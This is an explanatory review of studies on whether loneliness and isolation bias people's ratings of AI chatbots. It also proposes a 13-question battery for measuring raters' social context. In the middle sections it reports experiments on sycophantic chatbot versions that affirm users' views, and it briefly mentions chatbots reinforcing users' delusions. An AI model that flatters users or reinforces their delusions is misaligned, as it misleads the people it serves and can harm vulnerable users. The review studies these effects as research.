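Banks and Li also tested whether loneliness changed the link between believing that AI has a mind and seeing Jackie as a possible companion. It barely did, explaining at most 1% more of the variation in ratings. With only 46 people, this is weak evidence of no effect. The test is also narrower than the evaluator's question, because a lonely person might see more mind in a chatbot to begin with, even if loneliness doesn't change how strongly that belief is linked to seeing it as a possible companion.

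After the chat, participants rated Jackie's capacity to feel at 2.29 out of 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.25, which lets us convert the correlations into points on the scale. By the same conversion as for the robot ratings, a correlation of 0.15 would again raise the average by only about 0.1 points in a pool half a standard deviation lonelier than the public. If the 0.40 correlation for desire to connect holds up, a pool half a standard deviation higher on that measure would rate Jackie's capacity to feel about 0.25 points higher.

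### Intimacy and attachment style

*Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions. It measured intimacy by asking how strongly users agreed with five statements, including "My AI companion cares deeply for me". Intimacy in this sense is close to perceived empathy, so the survey is some of the most relevant evidence on whether lonely people overrate a chatbot's empathy. Across the whole sample, lonelier users reported slightly more intimacy (standardised slope 0.13).

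The researchers then divided the users by attachment style, counting people as secure if they scored low on both attachment anxiety and avoidance of closeness, and as insecure otherwise. Among insecure users, lonelier people felt more intimacy with their AI companions (slope 0.25, 95% interval 0.13 to 0.37). Among secure users, the slope was negative (−0.17, interval −0.36 to 0.03). The two slopes differ clearly, so attachment style seems to matter. But the interval for secure users includes zero, so the evidence that lonelier secure users feel less close to their companions is only suggestive.

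Among insecure users, the slope was steepest for avoidant people, who keep others at a distance (0.37), followed by people high in both avoidance and anxiety (0.26). For people who were only anxious, it was 0.10 and not significant. This order is surprising because attachment anxiety was the best predictor of anthropomorphism in Bartz's gadget study. Ciriello and colleagues suggest that avoidant people find closeness easier with a partner they can control and that can't hurt them. This is plausible, but only about 28 users were avoidant, and the interval for their slope runs from 0.06 to 0.69.

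If the difference between secure and insecure users replicates, two pools of raters with the same average loneliness could be biased by different amounts, or even in opposite directions.

### Do companion-app users simply like AI already?

Ciriello and colleagues recruited mostly in Replika communities on Reddit, Discord and Facebook, with support from the company that makes Replika. More than half of their respondents talked to their AI companion several times a day. These people probably already like AI, so their warm ratings are weak evidence of how lonely people in general would rate it. Ciriello and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may have biased their sample.

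The objection is certainly right about the average rating, because people who find companion chatbots cold or silly don't stay in Replika forums. The effect of selection on the comparison between lonely and non-lonely users is less obvious, because it can also hide or reverse an effect of loneliness. People who aren't lonely need some other reason to use a companion app, and finding chatbots humanlike is a good one, so the non-lonely users in a sample may find chatbots at least as humanlike as the lonely users do.

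Suppose loneliness has no effect on how humanlike people find chatbots, and that in a group of 200 lonely people and a group of 200 others, half of each group sees them as humanlike.

| | Lonely people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| See chatbots as humanlike | 100, of whom 40 join the app | 100, of whom 20 join the app |
| Do not see chatbots as humanlike | 100, of whom 20 join the app | 100, of whom 4 join the app |
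| Share of app users who see chatbots as humanlike | 40 of 60 (67%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |

In the full population, lonely people are as inclined as others to see chatbots as humanlike, but a researcher who surveyed only the app's users would conclude that they are less inclined to. This is because seeing chatbots as humanlike makes people who aren't lonely five times as likely to join the app, but makes lonely people only twice as likely. If it doubled the rate in both groups, the share of users who see chatbots as humanlike would be the same in each.

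Lai and colleagues found signs of the same imbalance among their students. Loneliness and mind perception both correlated with using chatbots for companionship (r = 0.19 and r = 0.39), and the link between mind perception and use was weaker among lonelier students. Selection could therefore account for some of the negative slope among Ciriello's secure users. It could also lead companion-app surveys to understate the effect of loneliness on ratings.

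Random assignment avoids much of this problem. Guingrich and Graziano's participants signed up for a paid study and did not choose Replika, and their later behaviour suggests that few were enthusiasts. In a follow-up four weeks after the study, 14 of 65 people from the Replika group said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 who had kept playing the word games. Some selection remains, because people with no patience for three weeks of daily tasks probably didn't apply, and about 12 people dropped out of the Replika group. If the dropouts left because the chatbot bored them, the average rating among those who stayed would be too high. The correlation between desire to connect and humanising Replika would change only if it was different among those who left.

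In some evaluations, though, the raters are self-selected users. A company that counts thumbs-up clicks in a companion app gets them from people like Ciriello's respondents. The Replika study can help that company estimate the effect of desire to connect alone, but the company's scores will still depend on who chose to download the app.

### Empathy ratings with the source hidden or disclosed

If loneliness distorts any rating of AI, perceived empathy is a likely one. In studies comparing AI-written and human-written replies, raters usually find the AI's more empathic. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), human replies averaged 3.71 for empathy and GPT-4 Turbo's averaged 4.18. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Ong and colleagues, which found an AI advantage of 0.54 standard deviations across 19 results. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate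 than expert humans* reports the same preference in four preregistered experiments, even when some of the human replies came from experts.

Lonely raters who are fond of AI could account for some of this preference. One way to test this is to hide which replies are the AI's. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) went further and gave some raters false information. They collected 100 pieces of relationship advice, half by people and half by GPT-4. They told some raters that people had written all of it, told others that an AI had, and told the rest nothing. In the first experiment, 641 raters, after exclusions, scored the quality of the advice from 1 to 5.

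| What raters were told | Human-written advice | AI-written advice | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote it | 3.64 | 4.13 | 0.49 |
| Nothing | 3.60 | 4.08 | 0.48 |
| An AI wrote it | 3.52 | 3.91 | 0.39 |

Raters preferred the AI's advice by about as much when they believed a person had written it, so fondness for AI can't explain the preference. They also thought the AI's texts showed more awareness of the reader's emotions and more desire to help, but not more sharing of the reader's feelings. Lonely raters might still respond more strongly than others to something in the writing itself, such as its warmth, and hiding the source would not remove that effect.

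Raters' characteristics could affect their scores. In Festor's first experiment, between 27% and 32% of the variance in scores came from some raters consistently scoring higher than others. The researchers adjusted for raters' own empathy, attitudes to AI and affinity for technology, but not for loneliness.

The effect of recent chatbot use could also be mistaken for an effect of loneliness. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), 52 students in Singapore spent five days chatting with ChatGPT as a friend and five days writing a journal, in random order. They rated the technology's empathy at 67.8 out of 100 after the chats and 51.6 after the journaling, while their ratings of its human-likeness did not differ significantly. Lai's lonelier students used chatbots for company more often. A lonely rater might therefore give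 a high empathy score because of recent conversations, as might a non-lonely rater with the same habits.

When people know the source of a reply and can choose it, loneliness could affect their choice, their rating or both. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose between a human and an AI reply, knowing which was which. They chose humans more often, but gave the AI's replies higher ratings when they did choose them. If lonely people chose the AI more often than others did, they would supply a larger share of its ratings, and its average could change even if no individual's opinion did.

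No published study seems to have tested whether loneliness changes the gap between ratings of AI-written and human-written replies, either when raters know the source or when they don't. Researchers could test this by adding a loneliness scale and the three questions about wanting company to Festor's design. If lonely raters preferred the AI's texts unusually strongly even when told that people had written them, something in the writing would be appealing to them. If they instead gave higher ratings to anything labelled as AI, including advice that people had written, they would be biased toward AI itself.

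## Whether seeing an AI as humanlike raises judgments of its competence

Lonely people may see slightly more humanity in a chatbot than others do, and people who want company may see more still. For an evaluator scoring accuracy, this matters only if people who find a chatbot humanlike also think it more capable. The effect of loneliness on competence ratings by this route is a product:

effect on perceived competence = a × b

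Here a is how much more humanlike an AI seems to a rater who is one standard deviation lonelier, and b is how much more competent an AI seems when it seems one standard deviation more humanlike. Suppose a is 0.15, which is compatible with the three chatbot studies compared earlier. If b were 1, the lonelier rater would score the AI's competence 0.15 standard deviations higher. If b were zero, loneliness could affect competence ratings only in some other way.

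### Making a chatbot more humanlike

The best evidence on this question comes from two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025). Participants chatted in their own language with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as favourite foods and cooking mishaps.

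In the first experiment, 1,100 people rated the chatbot on ten five-point scales. If the top two points of each scale count as agreement, 90% called it intelligent, 78% empathetic, 75% conscious and 68% humanlike, so at least 22% called it intelligent but not humanlike. When asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, about 32% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its grasp of their point of view and 23% its response speed. Only 9% mentioned intelligence.

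The second experiment used these answers to build four versions of the chatbot, and randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to one of them. Two versions had humanlike design features, including a name, a human emoji, informal language and a varying response speed. The other two had a robot emoji and answered neutrally and consistently. Within each pair, one version was warm, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the other kept to the facts.

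People rated the version of the chatbot with both the humanlike design and the sociable manner 0.39 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither. Each feature alone raised the rating by about 0.2 points. But the features had no significant effect on how competent, intelligent or conscious the chatbot seemed.

These results put a rough limit on b. The rise of 0.39 points is about 0.32 standard deviations. With about 600 people in each group, a difference in perceived competence would have been significant if it had exceeded

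1.96 × √(2/600) ≈ 0.11 standard deviations

The observed difference was therefore smaller than that, so the best estimate of b is at most 0.11 / 0.32, or about 0.35. With sampling error, b could be as high as about 0.7. If a is 0.15 and b is 0.7, a pool of raters half a standard deviation lonelier than the public would rate the AI's competence at most 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.7 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations higher, which is too small to matter in most evaluations.

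That calculation assumes that human-likeness built into a chatbot affects judgments the same way as human-likeness that a lonely person reads into it, which nobody has established. The friendlier version in the experiment may also have had little room to score higher on competence, if most people already found the plainest version intelligent. A chat about cooking also gives people few chances to see an AI succeed or fail at anything difficult.

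Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also measured trust with money. Each participant received 100 points, worth 2.5 US cents each, and decided how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled this amount, and the AI chose how much to return. Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (p = 0.97). With groups of this size, the result rules out a difference of more than about 0.11 standard deviations in either direction. However, the game mainly tests whether people expect the AI to treat them fairly, and they could expect that without trusting its competence at a task such as reading an X-ray.

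Responses also differed between countries in ways the averages don't show. In exploratory analyses, humanlike design increased self-reported trust in Brazil, while in Japan the version with humanlike features but no sociable manner reduced it. Lonely people might likewise respond differently from everyone else without changing the overall average. People who found the chatbot more humanlike also tended to trust it more. The researchers point out that this is only a correlation, and it could arise because some people give high ratings on every question.

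In a later paper, Fabes and colleagues cite the report of these two experiments (Schimmelpfennig et al., 2025) for the claim that loneliness correlates with anthropomorphism, emotional connection and trust toward chatbots. But the report's main text describes no loneliness measure and gives no such correlation. The background information listed there covers age, gender, education, religion, earlier use of language models and similar items, and the discussion names people experiencing loneliness among the groups that future research should study. Unless the supplementary materials contain an analysis that the main text never mentions, the citation is a mistake, and evaluators should not count it as evidence that lonely people trust AI more.

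### Intelligence and feelings

Many anthropomorphism scores, including Guingrich and Graziano's for Replika, combine beliefs about an AI's thinking with beliefs about its feelings. But these two kinds of belief may have opposite effects on whether people rely on an AI.

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested this with 410 American adults. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states from 1 to 100. Ten concerned intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

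The same people also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format.

When the advice conflicted with their own answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often, by roughly 3 percentage points for every 10 extra points they gave it. Those who attributed more experience switched somewhat less often, although this relationship was weaker (p = 0.04). Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may think an AI with emotions would be volatile or biased, and so less reliable on facts.

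If loneliness mainly makes people see feelings in an AI, it could therefore make them slightly less willing to take its factual advice. The effect might be reversed for advice about relationships, where a capacity for feeling seems more relevant. Banks and Li found a similar division in their small study. People who already believed that AI could think and plan saw more potential for the Replika character Jackie to inspire or improve them, while those who believed it could feel saw more potential for Jackie to be in tune with them.

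In the population task, people's reported trust also differed from their behavior. Participants who thought ChatGPT more conscious reported more trust in its advice generally (r = 0.25) but were no more likely to take it (r = −0.10). An evaluation based on questionnaires would record the extra trust, even though these participants did not act on it.

The task also shows how hard it is to tell when people are overrating an AI. Participants were right 62.7% of the time before seeing the advice, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. Each question had only two possible answers, so when a participant and the advice disagreed, exactly one was correct. Because they were about equally accurate overall, the advice must have been right in about half of these disagreements, and switching to it could not be expected to help. Participants' final accuracy was 63.1%, almost unchanged.

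Participants switched more than half the time, so they appear to have slightly overrated the advice. But they thought it came from ChatGPT, and the real ChatGPT might have given much more accurate populations than they did. Their opinion of ChatGPT could therefore have been accurate even if they overrated this advice. To measure overrating, an evaluator has to show raters the AI's real output.

### Warmth, trust and missed errors

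A warm manner may lead people to miss an AI's mistakes even if they don't consciously think it more competent. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and randomly assigned each person a warm or neutral chatbot to help answer them. Half of the chatbot answers each person saw were wrong. One wrong answer, for instance, named Venezuela instead of Colombia as the country with the second-highest plant biodiversity in South America. Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

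When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more than with the neutral one. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on opinions they already held, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and not on the answer itself. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. If lonely people respond more strongly to warmth, they might overlook more errors from a warm chatbot. A researcher could test this by adding a loneliness scale to the same design and counting the wrong answers each person accepts.

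Warmth may also affect trust when money is involved. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) reports a trust game with 400 Americans that varied how warm and competent a human or AI partner seemed. People trusted the AI partners less than the human ones, especially when the partners seemed cold. In the cross-national experiment's trust game, however, a warmer chatbot received no extra money, possibly because even the plain version of GPT-4o did not seem cold enough to lose people's trust.

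Loneliness might influence emotional trust in an AI more than confidence in its ability. In *How do consumers perceive virtual agents with behavioral realism?*, Sun and Chen (2026) distinguish cognitive trust, a rational judgment that someone can do what they are supposed to, from affective trust, an emotional bond based on closeness and warmth. They ran three experiments comparing virtual customer-service agents that gave scripted replies with agents that replied more naturally. People high in temporary loneliness were more willing to use the natural agents, while people high in lasting loneliness preferred the scripted ones. Sun and Chen attribute the difference to affective trust, which natural replies increased in the first group and reduced in the second.

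This fits the exploratory finding in *Robocalypse?* that only affective trust rose with loneliness. It also means that questions like "How much do you trust this assistant?" are poor measures of perceived competence, because some people will answer based on how close they feel to the assistant.

### Choosing an AI without thinking it more capable

Preferences are an even less direct measure of perceived competence, because people can prefer an AI for being pleasant, available or undemanding and still have a low opinion of what it can do.

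In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 Americans discuss a personal situation with three versions of the same model. A sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, a neutral version gave several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging version questioned the user's reasoning. After three turns with each, participants chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The versions had no descriptive labels and appeared in random order.

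Of the participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than those who chose either alternative to say that their AI had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that theirs gave the most objective advice.

These comparisons are between people who chose different versions, so they don't show how one person weighed understanding against usefulness. Another of the team's experiments provides better evidence because it randomly assigned 391 people to the sycophantic or neutral version. Participants rated the sycophantic version 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of their strengths. For informational support, which covers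 practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07 and not statistically significant.

Broader questions don't separate competence from reassurance as well. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a sycophantic AI rated their conversations as more helpful. A rater may call a conversation helpful because it was reassuring, so evaluators who want to measure competence should ask specifically about the accuracy or quality of the advice.

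Isolation did not clearly increase any of these effects. In the three-week experiment, the strength of people's social networks did not change the effect of sycophancy on any of the main outcomes, including how inclined they were to seek advice from AI instead of friends and family. This is some evidence that flattery does not work mainly on isolated people, although network strength is not the same as loneliness.

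People don't always like more flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied 1,500 people making decisions in 30 tasks, such as dividing money and forecasting the stock market. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what the user was inclined to do. When the researchers prompted a version to flatter more, the gap rose to 59 points, and people found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

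The two studies are compatible because one compared flattery with neutrality and the other compared heavy flattery with the usual amount. They also covered different subjects, which may matter because someone describing a quarrel with a sister may want reassurance, while someone forecasting share prices probably wants accuracy. Raters can evidently notice when flattery makes advice worse, at least for some tasks.

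Lonely people may also choose a machine to avoid dealing with other people. Yan, Yu and colleagues, in *Unpacking the psychological mechanisms of service robot adoption for lonely customers*, report a 2025 survey of 354 people in Britain about robots that greet customers and provide service in places such as hotels and restaurants. Lonelier people felt less need for human interaction (standardised path −0.159), and people who felt less need for it were more willing to use the robots (−0.634). Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

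−0.159 × −0.634 ≈ 0.10

The researchers calculate that the need for interaction accounted for 46% of the total relationship between loneliness and willingness to use the robots. The total was therefore about 0.22, leaving 0.12 unexplained. Perceived competence might account for some of the remainder, but the survey measured only loneliness, need for interaction, information overload and intention to use the robots. A single survey also can't show that loneliness caused the need for interaction or the willingness to use the robots. The paper at one point gives the sample size as 272.

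This is almost the opposite of what the three-factor theory would suggest, since the lonelier customers in this survey seem to have liked the robots partly because the robots let them avoid talking to anyone.

Sometimes people use AI because nothing else is available. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports that students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because it was accessible and anonymous and asking it carried little social risk. One student said AI was "terrible at math", and another said it was the only option at 2 AM. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for health and relationship advice. Some had mixed views of chatbots but used them when they had no other outlet. Isolated people are more likely to be in this position, so frequent use is weak evidence that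 they think highly of AI.

### Whether lonely people follow AI more

A more direct test is whether lonely people change their minds more when an AI disagrees with them. Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, recruited 354 adults in South Korea and measured their loneliness and experience of social exclusion. Participants then made eight judgments, some with a measurable answer, such as the number of blue shapes in a picture, and others open to interpretation, such as whether an artwork seemed slow-paced or fast-paced.

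After each judgment, participants saw four opinions and could revise their answer. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the opinions under either common Korean names or the names and logos of well-known AI services. The opinions themselves were identical. The researchers measured conformity as

conformity = (|before − M| − |after − M|) / (|before − M| + |after − M|)

where M is the average of the four opinions. Suppose someone first answers 3 on a ten-point scale, sees opinions that average 6.4, and changes the answer to 5. The distance from the average falls from 3.4 to 1.4, so conformity is (3.4 − 1.4) / (3.4 + 1.4) ≈ 0.42. A score of zero means that the person moved no closer.

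On average, participants followed the AI opinions slightly more than the human ones, by 0.05 on this index. But lonelier people followed the AI less, by 0.06 for each extra point on the loneliness scale (p = 0.002), which was enough to cancel out the AI's average advantage. Loneliness made no significant difference to how much people followed human opinions. The pattern was the same for social exclusion.

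This is the opposite of what the overrating claim predicts. Lee and colleagues discuss a theory that excluded people try to reconnect when they see a real chance of acceptance, and otherwise protect themselves or withdraw. That might explain the result, since agreeing with another person might bring acceptance but agreeing with an AI probably wouldn't. But the theory doesn't explain why lonelier people didn't follow the human opinions more, and the researchers had expected exclusion to matter more for human opinions than for AI ones.

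Loneliness was measured, not manipulated, so something else about lonelier participants, such as low mood, could explain the finding. Conformity also doesn't measure perceived competence, since a person may think an AI capable and still prefer their own answer. Participants did rate the credibility of every opinion from 1 to 7, so the ratings could be used to check whether lonelier people found the AI less credible or just gave it less weight. Determining whether they underrated the AI or sensibly ignored it would require comparing the opinions with the correct answers.

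Still, this is the most direct evidence on reliance, and it agrees in direction with Horstmann and Boußard's study, where lonelier people rated a talking device as slightly, but not significantly, less competent. Neither study measured how well the machine performed. The limited direct evidence therefore suggests that loneliness has no effect on perceived competence, or a slightly negative one. It can't rule out a positive effect in other settings, such as long conversations with a companion chatbot.

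### Cases of delusional belief

Some people have developed delusional beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the reinforcement of delusions among the severe outcomes that have attracted public concern, citing work by Moore and colleagues on chat logs of "delusional spirals". These cases are limited evidence that isolated people overrate AI, because they can't show how common the harm is among isolated users. They can show that a serious harm is possible and help researchers work out how it develops.

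To calculate a rate, a researcher needs the number of isolated users who developed such beliefs and the total number of isolated users. A collection of cases includes only some of the users who developed the beliefs and doesn't give the total. Comparing isolated users with others also requires knowing how likely cases in each group are to be discovered.

Suppose 20% of all users are isolated, and researchers collect 100 cases, 60 of which involve isolated people. If every case is equally likely to be reported, the beliefs are (60/20) / (40/80) = 6 times as common among isolated users as among other users. Other assumptions about reporting give very different answers.

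| Chance that an isolated person's case comes to light | How common the beliefs are among isolated users, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Half that of other cases | 12 times |
| The same | 6 times |
| Three times that of other cases | 2 times |
| Six times that of other cases | The same |

Isolation could hide cases, because an isolated person has fewer friends and relatives to notice that something is wrong. But journalists may be especially interested in stories about lonely people and chatbots, which would make these cases more likely to be reported.

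Even a correct comparison would not show that isolation caused the beliefs. The isolation could come afterwards, since someone who becomes convinced that a chatbot is conscious may withdraw from friends who disagree. Isolated people may also spend more hours with chatbots, which would give such beliefs more time to develop even if isolation did not affect judgment. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure isolation in a large group of users before any of them became ill, then follow everyone and record how much they used chatbots.

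A delusion is also very different from rating an AI half a point too high on a questionnaire. If 1 in 10,000 users developed one, a pool of 500 raters would have about a 5% chance of including at least one such person. These cases matter for product safety, but an evaluator can't use them to estimate how far the ordinary lonely rater's score is from the truth.

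## Measuring how isolated the raters are

To check whether lonely raters are skewing a set of scores, an evaluator has to know which raters are lonely. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, one of the most detailed public datasets of chatbot preferences. They asked 1,500 people from 75 countries about their age, education, employment, marital status, religion and experience with language models, but not whether they were lonely or how many people they saw. Marital status is a poor substitute for either, so evaluators have to ask their own raters. About a dozen questions are enough, as long as the raters answer them before they use the AI.

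### Loneliness scales

Researchers often measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 1978. Version 3 has 20 questions, such as "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?", and people answer each from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Nine of the questions, such as "How often do you feel close to people?", describe the opposite of loneliness, so researchers reverse those scores before adding all 20 into a total between 20 and 80.

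The reversed questions limit the error from people who agree with everything. Someone who answered "always" throughout would score 53, close to the midpoint of 50. In their Replika study, Guingrich and Graziano used a version in which all 20 statements describe loneliness, so the same person would get the highest possible score.

Shorter versions lose little information. *Depression and loneliness in Jamaicans with sickle cell disease* reports a correlation of 0.91 between an eight-item version and a 20-item one. *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults* gives a correlation of 0.82 for a three-item version. The three questions ask how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. People usually answer from 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often), for a total of 3 to 9. Researchers disagree about which scores count as lonely.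 *Clinical relevance of loneliness in the treatment of depression* notes that they most often use thresholds of above 4 or above 6. Evaluators should therefore analyse the full score instead of dividing raters into two groups.

None of these UCLA questions uses the word "lonely", because the scale's developers worried that people would not admit to it. Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues tested this in *One Lone Item* with 352 people on Prolific, who took part in pairs of partners, friends or relatives. Each person rated themselves and the other person on several scales and on the statement "I often feel lonely". If people hid their loneliness when asked directly, their own answers to that statement should have related to the other scales differently from the other person's answers about them. The two sets of answers gave nearly the same results. After adjusting for error and bias, the researchers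 estimated a correlation of 0.97 between the single statement and the three-item scale.

But everyone in that sample had someone who knew them well enough to rate them, so the sample probably included few very isolated people. A person who hides their loneliness when answering a questionnaire may also hide it from a partner. The single statement is still a reasonable choice for an evaluator who has room for only one question.

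### Contact with other people and the wish for company

Loneliness scales are a poor guide to how many people someone sees. Maher and colleagues found that a single-statement measure of loneliness correlated only 0.42 and 0.43 with two measures of social disconnection. Evaluators who want to know how isolated raters are have to measure isolation separately.

One option is the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, which Lubben and colleagues tested on older Europeans in 2006. Raters report how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters, and could call on for help, then answer the same three questions about friends. Each answer scores from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more), and a total below 12 out of 30 suggests isolation. Four of the six questions are about closeness or help, so the scale doesn't measure contact alone. It also leaves out colleagues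 and doesn't show whether a person wants more company. The retired surveyor who likes living alone would score low without being lonely, while the lonely student might list plenty of friends.

Evaluators can measure desire to connect with the three statements that Guingrich and Graziano wrote for the Replika study, such as "I want or need to talk to someone right now". People rate each statement from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely), and the score is the average. A week into the study, the word-game players averaged 1.46, so most of them must have answered near the bottom of the scale, which leaves little room to distinguish people who want no company from those who want a little. Agreeing with any of the three statements also raises the score, so people who agree with everything would appear to want company. An evaluator could add an unrelated statement, such as "I want or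 need something to eat right now", to identify them.

Two kinds of reliability help in comparing these measures. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the different questions in a scale, with 1 as the maximum. A retest correlation measures how closely people's scores match when they complete the scale again later.

| Measure | Sample question | Score range | Alpha | Retest correlation | What it misses |
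|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, 20 items | "How often do you feel close to people?" (reversed) | 20–80 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.71 | Amount of contact, wish for company now |
| UCLA, 8 items | "I feel left out" | 8–32 | 0.84 | 0.67 | The same |
| UCLA, 3 items | "How often do you feel left out?" | 3–9 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.72 | The same, and different kinds of loneliness |
| Single statement | "I often feel lonely" | One answer | Not applicable | 0.74 | The same as the 3-item scale |
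| Lubben, 6 items | "How many relatives do you see or hear from at least once a month?" | 0–30 (low = isolated) | 0.83 | Not given here | Whether the person wants more contact |
| Desire to connect, 3 items | "I want or need company right now" | 1–5 | Above 0.7 | Not reported | Lasting loneliness, amount of contact |

The figures for the 20-item scale come from *Hikikomori in the Middle East*, and the alphas for its short forms come from *Psychometric Evaluation of Three Versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale*. The retest correlations aren't strictly comparable, because Maher and colleagues retested adults on Prolific after 10 to 14 days, whereas the eight-item figure, from *Psychometric properties of the short-form UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8) among Chinese adolescents*, covers a retest interval of up to four weeks. A low retest correlation can also mean that people's loneliness really changed.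 For desire to connect, a low correlation wouldn't be a defect, since the wish for company is supposed to vary.

### A battery of 13 questions

The three-item UCLA scale, the six Lubben questions and the three desire-to-connect statements are a good combination for most evaluations because they cover all three parts of social context in 12 items. Evaluators should add a thirteenth item on how often the rater has used chatbots for company or personal advice in the past four months, because experience with chatbots could affect ratings separately from loneliness.

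The full UCLA scale would measure each rater's loneliness somewhat more precisely, but it would add 17 questions and still not measure contact or desire to connect. Evaluators can use more raters to offset the three-item scale's some loss of statistical power. Someone evaluating a companion chatbot might replace the three-item scale with the six-item De Jong Gierveld scale, which separates emotional from social loneliness and had a retest correlation of 0.79 in Maher's sample. They should also consider a short attachment questionnaire, since attachment style appeared to matter among users of AI companions.

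Measuring isolation costs little. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had one group only report their loneliness each day on the three-item scale, which took 1.4 minutes on average. All 13 questions might take three minutes. Prolific recommends paying $12 an hour, the rate used in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). At that rate, the questions would cost $0.60 per rater, or $300 for 500 raters, before platform fees.

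### Why the questions have to come first

Talking to an AI can change how lonely a person feels, so answers about loneliness given afterwards may partly reflect the conversation. In one of De Freitas's experiments, 1,381 people spent 15 minutes with one of three chatbots built on the same model: a caring companion, a formal assistant, or one that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Participants rated their loneliness out of 100 before and after, and also rated how much the chatbot had made them feel heard.

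| Chatbot | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 36.3 | 27.5 | 70.6 |
| Assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 | 24.9 |
| Limited chatbot | 36.6 | 37.1 | 11.5 |

The three groups were about equally lonely at the start. But an evaluator with only the later scores would see that the least lonely group felt most heard, and might conclude that people who aren't lonely overrate an AI's empathy. The same could happen within a single group if the raters who enjoyed the conversation most also felt the most relief from loneliness, which would make loneliness and favourable ratings look negatively related.

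Desire to connect may change too. Guingrich and Graziano found that Replika users wanted company more than word-game players did on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49). The groups did not differ significantly on day 1 or day 21. The researchers interpret the higher scores as a greater desire to connect with other people, but the statements don't specify human company, so some participants may have meant Replika's.

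Longer-term evidence on loneliness is less encouraging than De Freitas's. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants ended slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Those who used it for longer each day ended lonelier and less social than lighter users, after adjusting for their initial levels of loneliness and socialising. The study had no group without AI, so the average changes could have come from something else, such as the season. Participants also chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

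Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes the results. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used them more tended to feel more isolated four months after that. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people later used chatbots more, but greater use did not predict less connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analyses were exploratory.

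*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) reports on 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbot characters. The researchers surveyed 439 of them again after about a year. People who remained more engaged with the chatbots had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person, and this lower contact statistically accounted for much of the link between engagement and well-being. But the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so it may have fallen before chatbot use rose.

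| Study | Length | Loneliness | Contact or desire to connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes, or 15 minutes a day for a week | Lower after talking to a companion | Not measured |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | No significant difference from word games | More desire to connect in weeks 1 and 2, no difference in week 3 |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Slightly lower overall, higher with heavier use | Slightly less socialising overall, less still with heavier use |
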